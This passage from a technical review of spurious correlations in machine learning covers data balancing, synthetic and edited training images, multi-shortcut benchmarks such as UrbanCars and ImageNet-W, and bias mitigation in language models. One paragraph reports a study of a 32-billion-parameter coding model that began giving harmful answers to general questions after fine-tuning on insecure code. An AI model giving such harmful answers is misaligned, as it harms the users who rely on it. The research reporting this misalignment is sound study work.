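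Testing for reliance on a necessary feature is also difficult because the feature's context has to change too. On non-entailed pairs with high overlap, RoBERTa was 93.6% accurate on MultiNLI and 56.2% accurate on HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the difference may be due to unfamiliar grammar.

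### When the causal structure allows balancing to work

Schrouff and colleagues approach the same problem through the causes that produce the data. They divide the input into a main part, which has no causal link to the spurious attribute Z, and everything else. Joint balancing gives a classifier that is both accurate and unaffected by changes in the correlation between Z and the label if two conditions hold in the original data:

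- Given Z, the rest of the input is independent of the label and the main part.
- Given the label, the main part is independent of Z.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they describe the best possible classifier. A trained network also has to come close to that classifier. The table applies the conditions to four cases the researchers tested.

| Case | Condition that fails | Robust after balancing | Best possible accuracy |
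|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured strip | None | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews that readers rated for helpfulness | Second | Yes | No |
| Digits with a strip and a correlated green cross | First | No | No |
| Digits with a strip whose colour depends on both the digit and Z | First | No | No |

In the last case, the strip has one colour if the label and Z are both 0 and the other colour otherwise. Suppose balancing makes the label and Z independent and each value equally common. Every image with the first colour still has label 0, and images with the second colour are twice as likely to have label 1 as label 0. The colour therefore predicts the label even though Z no longer does. On test images without this link between colour and digit, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%.

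The review case is different because the text causes the label. Suppose readers rate a review as helpful if it is informative or if it is about a popular product. Suppose also that a marker word tends to appear in reviews of popular products. Helpful reviews without the marker are more likely to be informative than helpful reviews with it. Balancing preserves this difference within each label, so the marker becomes correlated with how informative a review is, although the two were originally unrelated.

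Schrouff and colleagues' experiment used Amazon reviews, with artificial word endings as the marker. Worst-group accuracy was 9.2% with class balancing alone and 39.9% with joint balancing. But accuracy on data like each model's own training set was 65.8% with class balancing and 57.4% with joint balancing.

Combining balancing with a penalty that makes predictions independent of the marker gave lower accuracy than the penalty alone. The penalty is suitable for the original reviews, but balancing makes the marker correlated with how informative a review is, so the penalty then discards that information too.

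These conditions may help explain why the objection to independence comes mainly from language research. Object recognition usually resembles the first case, because the object produces the pixels, whereas a helpfulness rating is a response to the text. The causal direction is not always clear, though. Eisenstein notes that a reviewer may decide on a verdict before writing, in which case the label causes the text.

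Balancing can also fall short on images. When Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and starting from a pretrained network raised it to 72.6%. Overall accuracy with pretraining was 87.4%, so a considerable gap remained. Further tests led them to suspect another correlated feature that they had not balanced.

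### Balancing a few known, harmful features

People who balance data can reply that they never needed every word to be independent of the label. Balancing the few features that a model uses but should not use may be enough. The four-review example does not count against this, since nobody would choose to balance "very good" in a sentiment task.

*UNMASK* provides the best recent evidence for this reply by describing an automated way to choose the features. A language model proposes patterns in the text and writes each one as a small test that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model then edits texts to remove each pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

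On CivilComments, this produced ten patterns, most involving references to groups of people. The researchers balanced the data on the nine that passed the strictest test and retrained the last layer of BERT, another older language model. Accuracy in the worst of 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Balancing on the tenth pattern as well did not help here, and worst-group accuracy fell to 70.7%.

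The same method gives some reason to doubt that every single-word correlation is harmful. In two film review datasets, it found words strongly associated with a label, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these words had enough examples to test, and none counted as a shortcut, because removing the word while preserving the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. Balancing on these words left accuracy on one of the datasets almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1%. This part of the study used one training run and tested reliance on words one at a time or in small sets, not understanding in Gardner and colleagues' sense.

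Results were less favourable for sentence pairs, where the main shortcuts were overlap and negation, which Joshi and colleagues class as necessary features. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups did not help. Combining reweighting with a second model that uses only the shortcut features gave the largest improvement on HANS, raising BERT from 52.4% to 65.0%. The main model then learns less from examples that the second model classifies correctly. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained only about 4 points.

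Balancing can also preserve the useful signal if the new examples differ in the right way. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, selected the word pairs in SNLI's second sentences that were most closely tied to a label. A language model then rewrote the first sentence to change the label and left the second unchanged. In the resulting test set, half of the examples containing "nobody is" were contradictions, instead of all of them, but the two sentences together still determined the label.

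A small network trained this way classified both versions of an example correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1% when it trained only on the selected examples and their rewrites, and to 88.4% when half its training data was a changing sample of the original dataset. The same procedure produced the training and test examples, so part of the gain could come from learning the style of the rewrites.

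Knowing which groups a model already represents similarly could save some of this effort. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%, for text and medical images. Accuracy on some subgroups was just as high when the data included no examples from them, but accuracy on one source of skin images was almost 10% lower. Changing the share had a larger effect when the model's internal representations of the subgroups were further apart. For two large radiology models, balancing by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised subgroup accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity had little effect. These experiments changed how common a subgroup was, not its correlation with the label, so they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

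With larger language models, the harder problem may be naming the spurious feature. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a 32-billion-parameter coding model that began giving harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming after it was trained on examples of insecure code. The proposed method removed all of the measured harmful behaviour and kept 98% of the model's gains on the coding task, without labels for the unwanted property.

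Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, also avoid balancing. They split each prediction into two steps that are meant to be free of the bias. With 100 training examples, their models of about 3 billion parameters did better than ordinary fine-tuning and some larger models on two reasoning benchmarks, including on unfamiliar kinds of question. Such methods are most useful when nobody can tell which examples have the unwanted feature, which makes balancing impossible.

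## Do edited and generated images leave a new cue?

When the classes are equal and p is 0.9, SPIRE turns 200 natural photographs into 360 images, with 90 in each group. Neither the presence of a person nor a trace of editing then predicts on its own whether an image contains a racket, but the two together do. The following calculation uses the group sizes that Plumb and colleagues give, but the calculation itself is not theirs.

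| Group | Natural images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 0 |
| Just Main | 10 | 80 |
| Just Spurious | 10 | 80 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 |

SPIRE adds edited images only to the two groups that were too small, so an edited image shows a racket exactly when it shows no person. A model could therefore ignore the racket and predict one whenever a natural image shows a person or an edited image shows no person. This rule is right on 180 of the 200 natural images and all 160 edited ones, or 340 of 360 (94.4%).

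The old rule, "person means racket", was right on 90% of the original data, so the repaired data reward the new rule even more. The same is true for any p between 0.5 and 1. SPIRE adds 2p − 1 edited images per natural one, so the new rule's accuracy is

(p + 2p − 1) / (1 + 2p − 1) = (3p − 1) / (2p),

which is higher than p by (2p − 1)(1 − p) / (2p).

The two rules give the same answers on natural photographs, so a network that learned the new rule would still miss rackets without people as often as before, even though it would fit the repaired data well. But a network that recognised rackets would get all 360 images right, so a network can fit the data without using the joint cue.

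### Why adding images cannot remove the cue

The problem extends beyond SPIRE. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) proved in *From Fake to Real* that when synthetic images are added to a biased set of real ones, the label still depends on the combination of the spurious feature and the image's source (real or synthetic). This holds no matter how many images one adds or to which groups.

The reason is that the real images stay as they were. Independence would require

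P(racket | person, real) = P(racket | no person, real) = P(racket).

In the example, the first two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and adding synthetic images changes neither.

The theorem assumes that the most common value of the spurious feature differs between classes. COCO's rackets do not meet this condition, because people appear in most photographs with rackets and in slightly more than half of those without. But the shorter argument above applies whenever the label and the spurious feature are dependent in the real data.

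There are several ways to avoid this problem. One can balance the real and synthetic images separately. Balancing the real images means discarding or reweighting some of them, which requires real examples from every group, and SPIRE's synthetic images are not balanced. One can also train only on synthetic images, or use the two sources at different stages of training. Finally, if the network cannot distinguish real images from synthetic ones, the dependence remains in the data but the network cannot exploit it.

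### Mixing the sources or separating them

Qraitem and colleagues compare two ways of mixing synthetic images with real ones. Uniform balancing adds synthetic images to the smaller groups until the groups are equal in size. Additive balancing adds a synthetic set that is already balanced. The table shows how each would combine 160 synthetic images with the 200 photographs.

| Method | Synthetic images added | Accuracy of "person means racket" | Best accuracy using only person and source |
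|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80 in Just Main, 80 in Just Spurious | 50% | 94.4% |
| Additive | 40 in each group | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Uniform balancing removes the old correlation but creates the same joint cue as SPIRE does. Additive balancing creates no reversed cue among the synthetic images, but it only dilutes the old correlation.

From Fake to Real trains a network on balanced synthetic images and then fine-tunes it on real ones. Each stage uses only one kind of image, so the network cannot use whether an image is real or synthetic to predict its label. But the old shortcut still helps predict labels in the real images, so the method depends on the network keeping what it learned in the first stage. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using group DRO or resampling in the second stage.

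They tested the methods on three datasets with images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. SpuCo Animals has two kinds of dog and two kinds of bird, with the background as the spurious feature. For UTKFace, the task was to identify sex, with age as the spurious feature. For CelebA-HQ, it was to detect smiling, with sex as the spurious feature. They varied the share of each class that fitted the shortcut from 90% (95% for SpuCo Animals) to 99.9%. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over these levels in the first two rows.

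| Dataset and network | Real images only | Uniform | Additive | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpuCo Animals, ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 59.5% | 48.9% | 72.6% |
| UTKFace, ResNet-50 | – | 36.5% | 40.2% | 56.2% |
| CelebA-HQ, vision transformer | 54.2% | 64.9% | 60.1% | 82.8% |

On the two face datasets, mixing worked less well as the correlation became stronger, while two-stage training remained stable. At 95% correlation on UTKFace, two-stage training led mixing by more than 10 points. On SpuCo Animals, mixing was also stable across correlation levels, but it scored lower than two-stage training.

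Reweighting the mixture also helped. Averaged over the three datasets and all levels, group DRO, resampling or last-layer retraining raised additive balancing from 52.6% to as much as 69.0%. Two-stage training reached 70.3% without any of these methods. The researchers suggest that reweighting a mixture is harder because it has to balance every group separately for each source, which doubles the number of groups.

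Later results were less favourable to fine-tuning the whole network on biased data. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, ran From Fake to Real on CelebA's blond hair task with 99.9% of the training images fitting the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 22.8%, below the 31.7% of ordinary training. It was 77.1% with a second procedure, which also used Stable Diffusion images but refitted only the last layer on the real data. The two procedures also used different loss functions, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole difference.

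### Do networks use the joint cue?

Two-stage training clearly did better than mixing in the experiments by Qraitem and colleagues, but their evidence that the joint cue was responsible is indirect. In plots of the networks' internal representations, real and synthetic images formed separate clusters after mixing but lay closer together after two-stage training. Maps of influential pixels showed that the networks trained on mixed data used backgrounds and, in some synthetic images, generation errors such as a dog's paw with three toes. These results suggest that the networks could tell real images from synthetic ones, but not that they combined this cue with the background.

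Some of their other results suggest different explanations:

- Training on real images first and synthetic ones second also keeps the sources apart, but it reached only 59.6% on SpuCo Animals, about the same as uniform mixing. The researchers suspect that the network overfitted the synthetic images.
- On CelebA-HQ, pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 69.6%, and balanced pretraining raised it to 82.3%. Almost half of the gain therefore came without balance.
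- Pixelating, blurring and adding noise to the synthetic images should make them easier to identify. On UTKFace this cost uniform mixing 7.0 points and additive mixing 7.3, but it also cost two-stage training 5.6.

If a network trained with uniform mixing learns the joint cue, it should reverse the shortcut on synthetic images and so do worst there on the feature combinations that are common in the real data. But the paper describes the mixed networks as biased against the minority groups on both real and synthetic images, which is what the old shortcut would produce.

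The comparison by Basu and colleagues is better evidence. They fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion on clusters of similar images from each group, so that the generated images would resemble the dataset. They then trained classifiers on different combinations of real and generated images. The table gives the classifiers' worst-group accuracy.

| Training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
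| Real only | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| All real images plus a balanced generated set | 77.9% | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| Real and generated images, with equal groups overall | 79.1% | 46.7% | 70.4% |
| Generated only | 87.4% | 83.9% | 66.9% |
| Generated first, then the last layer on real images | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

The most telling result is on CelebA with equal groups, where sex alone did not predict hair colour in the training set. The network still did no better on its worst group than one trained only on the biased real images. This would happen if the network had learned the shortcut for real images and something else for generated ones. Basu and colleagues attribute the result more generally to the mismatch between the two kinds of image, and they did not test whether the network combined sex with whether an image was real or generated. The effect was smaller on Waterbirds, and on UTKFace,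 adding a balanced generated set to the real images worked nearly as well as two-stage training.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *AIM-Fair* that the opposite order can work too. They trained a smile-detection network on biased CelebA photographs, then fine-tuned it on balanced generated images. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% with ordinary training, 75.1% when generated images filled the smaller groups, and 82.7% when the whole network was trained on the photographs and then on the generated images.

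They raised this to 84.2% by updating only the parameters whose gradients changed a lot with the balance of the data but little with its source. They identified these parameters by comparing the gradients from real data, equally biased generated data and balanced generated data. This method directly attempts to separate the useful difference between the datasets from the unwanted one, but it does not measure whether the mixed network used a joint cue.

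### Detecting and combining the two parts

A network can use the joint cue only if it can detect both parts and combine them. A grey box is easy to detect. Generated images may also be identifiable, even if they look natural to people. Qraitem and colleagues cite research showing that diffusion models, the type of generator used here, leave fingerprints that recognition models can detect.

Combining the parts is harder because neither predicts the label alone. Suppose that a network's final layer receives one number for whether there is a person and another for whether the image is edited. In SPIRE's 360 images, 90 of the 180 pictures with people contain a racket, as do 80 of the 160 edited pictures. For logistic regression with zero weights, the gradient for feature x is proportional to

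Σ (y − 0.5)x,

where y is 1 if there is a racket and 0 if there is not. This sum is zero for both features and for the constant term. Since the loss is convex, zero weights are optimal, and the final layer ignores both features.

The last layer can therefore use this cue only if an earlier layer already represents the combination. Training the whole network can create that representation, but refitting only the last layer cannot. Refitting only the last layer gives less protection when rackets are rare, because an artifact is then informative even without the person.

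*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) is consistent with this argument. It clusters the images in each class by their features, without using group labels, and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to generate more images like those in the rare clusters. It then trains a network on real and generated images, and refits the last layer on a balanced set of only generated images. Since no real images are used in this second step, whether an image is real or generated cannot help predict its label. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs with different objects.

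| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Mixed data, no refitting | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real data, last layer refitted on generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Mixed data and refitting | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The third row uses the best of three sizes for the refitting set. On Waterbirds and CelebA, refitting accounts for most of the gain, while mixing alone adds only 4 to 5 points. Adding generic images from Stable Diffusion instead lowered accuracy slightly on both. Luo and colleagues mention the concern about artifacts from mixing but do not report testing whether the network can identify generated images or uses an image's source as part of a cue.

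### Edited copies alongside their originals

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) edits real photographs instead of generating new ones. A vision-language model lists the attributes in each image, and the method selects the attribute that gives the most information about each class. A text-guided editor then makes two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature changed and one with the main feature changed. The training set includes the original and both copies.

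They concentrate on datasets in which every original follows the shortcut. One such dataset contains only young women and old men, and the task is to recognise age. Editing an image of a young woman produces a young man and an old woman, and editing an image of an old man produces the same two combinations. If all the edits succeed, one third of the training images are originals that follow the shortcut, and two thirds are edited images that contradict it. The rule "predict age from sex in originals and reverse the prediction in edited images" is then correct for every training image.

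A network that relied only on this rule would score 0% on unedited photographs of young men and old women. The actual network scored 62.5%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary training, so it had learned more than the joint cue. But it scored 98.9% on young women and old men. The joint cue could explain part of this gap, as could poor edits or the difficulty of recognising age.

Seo and colleagues kept the original images because they feared that using only the edited images might introduce new biases. With these edits, doing so would have completely reversed the old correlation. Keeping the originals avoids this reversal but makes the joint cue available.

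They also compared editing with generating new images from altered captions. On the age task, accuracy averaged over images that follow and contradict the shortcut was 68.6% with the original data, 80.7% with edited images, and 62.0% with generated ones. Generated images may be easier to identify, but they also changed the pose and camera angle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of artifacts. In a separate study, 22 people rated the naturalness of 80 edited photographs at an average of 4.3 out of 5. The researchers did not test whether a classifier could detect the edits.

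### When editing every image helps

If every training image is edited, whether an image is edited gives no information about its label, alone or in combination with another feature. This requires leaving out the originals, and the kind of edit must not depend on the label.

SPIRE's method for runways and streets edits a copy of every photograph but meets neither condition. It keeps the originals, and it puts most of its grey boxes in runway pictures, so discarding the originals would not be enough to meet both.

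AutoBackSwap meets both conditions. It replaces some land backgrounds with other land backgrounds, so those images are edited too. A network trained this way sees only edited images but must still work on natural photographs.

Alavi also recommends editing every input. When a simulated repair edited only half of them, only 35% of the accuracy losses predicted for full editing occurred. In another test, Alavi's search for shortcuts measured how much an edit changed a network's score. When it initially compared this with the effect of minor pixel changes, it flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When placebo edits served as the comparison, it flagged none. Large edits can therefore change a network's output even when the spurious feature stays the same, which makes unedited images a poor comparison.

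Waterbirds is a poor benchmark for detecting this problem because its original images are already composites of birds and backgrounds. Swapping the background repeats the process that created the dataset, so edited and original images have similar editing traces. If the originals were ordinary photographs, only the edited images would have these traces.

### Edits that damage the main feature

An edit can also change the main feature while the image keeps its old label. Automated methods use a validator, usually another model, to reject such edits, but validators make mistakes. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network that learned to propose edits painted over the object, but the validator accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

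Alavi calculates how many such mistakes the linear model behind the coverage theorems can tolerate. Let ρ be the share of images in which the main feature agrees with the label, and δ the share of training images with a faulty edit that reverses the main feature. After the faulty edits, the main feature agrees with the label in a share

ρ(1 − δ) + (1 − ρ)δ = ρ − δ(2ρ − 1).

In the logistic regime, the main feature still outweighs the uncovered spurious features, whose total salience is R, if the share above is greater than σ(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R)), so δ must stay below

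δ* = (ρ − σ(R)) / (2ρ − 1).

Suppose ρ is 0.95 and two uncovered features have saliences of 1.5 and 1. Then σ(2.5) is about 0.924, and the classifier can tolerate faulty edits in only 2.9% of the images. Covering the weaker feature raises the limit to about 15%, and covering both raises it to 50%, so broader coverage makes faulty edits less harmful.

Unequal classes lower the limit. If the rarer class has share π, the formula uses R + |log(π / (1 − π))| in place of R. With both features covered and π = 0.21, the limit falls from 50% to about 18%.

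In the max-margin regime, a single faulty edit can make a classifier lose the main feature completely. Suppose an edit removes the racket from a picture labelled "racket" but leaves the tennis court, a feature the repair does not cover. Apart from the features that the repair does cover, the result looks the same as a genuine picture of an empty court, which has the opposite label. A classifier that fits the faulty example must therefore get the genuine one wrong. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the classifier fitted it. Regularisation restored some tolerance of faulty edits, and in theory one genuine training example that contradicts the uncovered feature also prevents the complete loss of the main feature.

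### Tests with deliberate errors and generated edits

Alavi tested the formula by pasting in birds of the wrong class while keeping the old labels. The images had two spurious features, the background and a watermark. With only the background covered, faulty edits in 5% of the images reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The original predicted limit for this case was 10%, which was too high. After seeing this failure, Alavi derived a correction for unequal classes, which gives a limit of 3%.

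With both features covered, the corrected limit was 21%, and the network predicted only the larger class at error rates of 20% or more. Both corrected limits match the results, but they need a new test because the correction was derived from a failed prediction.

A harder test used photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, such as coloured borders. When the edits covered all four shortcuts, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% if 30% of the edits were faulty. Accuracy declined gradually, without the sharp limit the formula predicts, so the formula is at best a rough guide for deep networks.

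Checking a small sample of accepted edits can prevent much of this damage. On the bird images, all 50 sampled examples of one type of edit showed the wrong bird, so the procedure rejected that type. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with this check and 85.6% without it.

Edits by a generative model had a different problem. The table compares worst-group accuracy under these edits and under exact edits, which use the benchmarks' own operations for changing backgrounds, watermarks and nearby objects. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car.

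| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |

The generated edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Most accepted edits therefore left the old correlation in place. On CelebA, where exact edits were not available, worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with generated edits and 44.8% with ordinary training. In two of the three CelebA runs, the procedure kept no edits, and in the third, the check removed the edit that directly changed sex. A validator therefore has to confirm both that the spurious feature has changed and that the main feature has not.

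## Does reliance move to other features in trained networks?

Repairing one shortcut can lower accuracy on examples where another spurious feature is misleading. This can happen because the model gives the other feature more weight, as in Khani and Liang's linear model, or because it no longer benefits from the repaired one, as in Alavi's. Experiments on trained networks have repeatedly found this drop in accuracy, but few separate the two causes.

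### A small effect in face photographs

Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to detect whether a person was wearing lipstick. Along with each photograph, the network received labels for hair colour and earrings. They then removed the hair-colour label and trained the network again. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs. (The original table names a necklace instead of earrings, but its figures match those that the paper gives elsewhere for earrings.)

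| Group | With the hair-colour label | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick and earrings | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Lipstick only | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Earrings only | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| Neither | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| All images | 83.9% | 83.5% |

Accuracy rose slightly where the earrings pointed to the right answer and fell where they pointed to the wrong one, as it would if the network relied more on earrings. Khani and Liang also ran a stricter test, which counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct whichever value the earrings label had. This lowered overall accuracy by 15.4 points before the removal and by 16.8 points after it.

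Reliance on earrings therefore increased only slightly. The experiment, like the theory, removed an input instead of rebalancing data, so it is only indirect evidence about rebalancing.

### Two spurious features in UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two spurious features at once. Each image is a composite with a car in the centre, a background and another object on the right. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The backgrounds and objects are also either urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or country (a forest road, a cow).

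In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of images, and they are independent of each other given the type of car. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the object in 4.75%, only the background in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car type, background and object.

Li and colleagues first compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights the test groups by their frequency in training. They then measure how far accuracy falls below this figure in three cases:

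- **Background gap:** only the background fails to match the car.
- **Co-object gap:** only the object fails to match.
- **Combined gap:** neither matches.

They compared four methods that use labels for the spurious features. Undersampling and last-layer retraining on balanced data both rebalance the data. Group DRO changes the training objective, and domain-independent training fits a separate classifier for each value of the spurious feature. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a negative gap means accuracy was higher than in-distribution accuracy.

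| Labels used | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Co-object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | Undersampling | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
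| Object | Undersampling | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Both | Undersampling | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Both | Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | Domain-independent | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

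With labels for only one feature, every method narrowed that feature's gap and widened the other feature's gap. Of the two rebalancing methods, undersampling widened the other gap the most of any method, roughly quadrupling the background gap when the object was labelled. Last-layer retraining widened it the least, by only 2 to 4 points, but also narrowed the labelled feature's gap the least.

With labels for both features, all four methods narrowed all three gaps, but undersampling greatly lowered accuracy. Alavi, who rebuilt the dataset with the original code, reports 4,000 training images per car type. In only about 10 of these, neither feature matches the car type. Undersampling to equalise the eight groups therefore leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images.

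### Lost help or greater reliance?

The wider gaps could reflect lost help alone, since the co-object gap concerns images whose background matches the car.

One can allow for this by giving matching and non-matching backgrounds equal weight, then comparing accuracy with matching and non-matching objects. Li and colleagues did not do this calculation, but it uses their results. Under ordinary training, accuracy is 33 points lower with a non-matching object than with a matching one. After the repairs that use background labels, the gap is 28 points with domain-independent training, 32 with last-layer retraining, 38 with undersampling and 40 with group DRO.

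In the other direction, a non-matching background causes a 37-point drop under ordinary training. After the repairs that use object labels, the drop is 38 points with domain-independent training, 39 with last-layer retraining, 44 with group DRO and 64 with undersampling.

The lost help therefore seems to explain most of the widening. Only undersampling on the object showed a strong sign of greater reliance on the background. It left only about 800 training images, and the background still matched the car in 95% of them, so having so little data may have made the background shortcut harder to avoid.

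### Repairs without labels for the spurious features

Methods such as Just Train Twice (JTT) roughly rebalance the data by giving more weight to images that a first, briefly trained network got wrong. EIIL uses a first network to divide the data into groups, then changes the training objective.

Which gap these methods widened depended on how long the first network had trained. After one pass through the data, that network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

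| Method | Passes by the first network | Background gap | Co-object gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

A network that has mainly learned the background makes most of its mistakes where the background is misleading, so the second stage corrects for the background. One more pass reversed the result.

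CutMix, a data augmentation method that pastes part of one image into another, widened the background gap to 45.0 points but narrowed the co-object gap to 4.8. Another augmentation method, which edits images to counter spurious features, eliminated the co-object gap but widened the background gap by 0.7 points. Li and colleagues count that increase as amplifying the background shortcut, but it is very small, and the combined gap fell from 69.2 points to 19.4.

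### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a spurious feature that nobody had added on purpose. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

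The ImageNet-W test set adds a similar transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. This lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by an average of 26.7. The watermark also affected versions of CLIP trained on up to 2 billion captioned web images, some of which show cartons with watermarks.

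The researchers then tried to repair ResNet-50 by retraining its last layer on images edited to change either the watermark, the texture or the background. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when each feature changed, and how much carton accuracy rose when the watermark was added.

| Training | Loss from watermark | Rise for cartons | Loss from texture | Loss from background |
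|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark edits | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture edits | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background edits | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each type of edit reduced the loss from the feature it targeted, with much smaller side effects than in UrbanCars. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the rise for cartons from 30 to 36 points amounts to three images. Li and colleagues suggest that changing the texture can make the watermark stand out more, but these differences are too small to establish that.

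### The last-layer ensemble

Li and colleagues designed the last-layer ensemble for cases where edits that help with one feature interfere with those for another. It has one shared network and several final layers. One final layer trains on unedited images, and each of the others trains on images with a single type of edit. Another classifier learns to predict the type of edit, and its predictions determine the weight of each final layer on a new image. This classifier's gradients do not reach the shared network, so training it cannot make the shared network detect the edits.

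The method needs a list of the spurious features and a way to edit each one, but it doesn't need labels for individual images. On UrbanCars, it swapped backgrounds and co-objects between the two types of car. In-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, and the background, co-object and combined gaps fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

On ImageNet, removing the classifier that recognises the edits and averaging the final layers equally raised the loss from the watermark from 6.2 points to 17.8. With a single final layer trained on all the edits, the loss was 6.7 points, but the network was more sensitive to the background and, on one of the two texture tests, to texture. Most of the improvement on the watermark therefore came from training on watermark edits at all, whether alone or with the other edits.

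### Debiasing language models one dimension at a time

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for similar side effects in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They tested four methods. Two subtract a direction associated with a bias from the model's internal representations, in either one layer or five. The third adds an instruction to the prompt, and the fourth edits some of the model's weights. None of them rebalances training data. Each run targeted one type of stereotype (race, religion, gender or profession), and the researchers then tested the model for all four types.

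They used StereoSet, a benchmark that follows a sentence with a stereotyped continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that is unrelated. Let L be the percentage of items on which the model finds at least one of the two related continuations more likely than the unrelated one, and S the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype. The overall score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

The score for the targeted dimension improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 runs. The scores for the other dimensions worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 comparisons.

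The score also measures coherence, so the 31.5% figure can't be read as the share of cases in which bias moved to another dimension. A model with L = 95 and S = 60 scores 76. If L falls to 85 and S stays at 60, the score falls to 68, although the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. The averages also suggest general damage, since targeting race lowered the score for profession by 3.20 points, about as much as targeting profession itself did (3.16).

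When Chand and colleagues looked only at how often models preferred stereotypes, they found many runs in which the preference weakened for the targeted bias and strengthened for others. Some of this may be noise, since the religion test had only 78 items and one changed answer moves S by 1.3 points. The study gives a reason to test more than the targeted bias, but it provides little evidence about rebalancing.

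### Covering shortcuts one at a time

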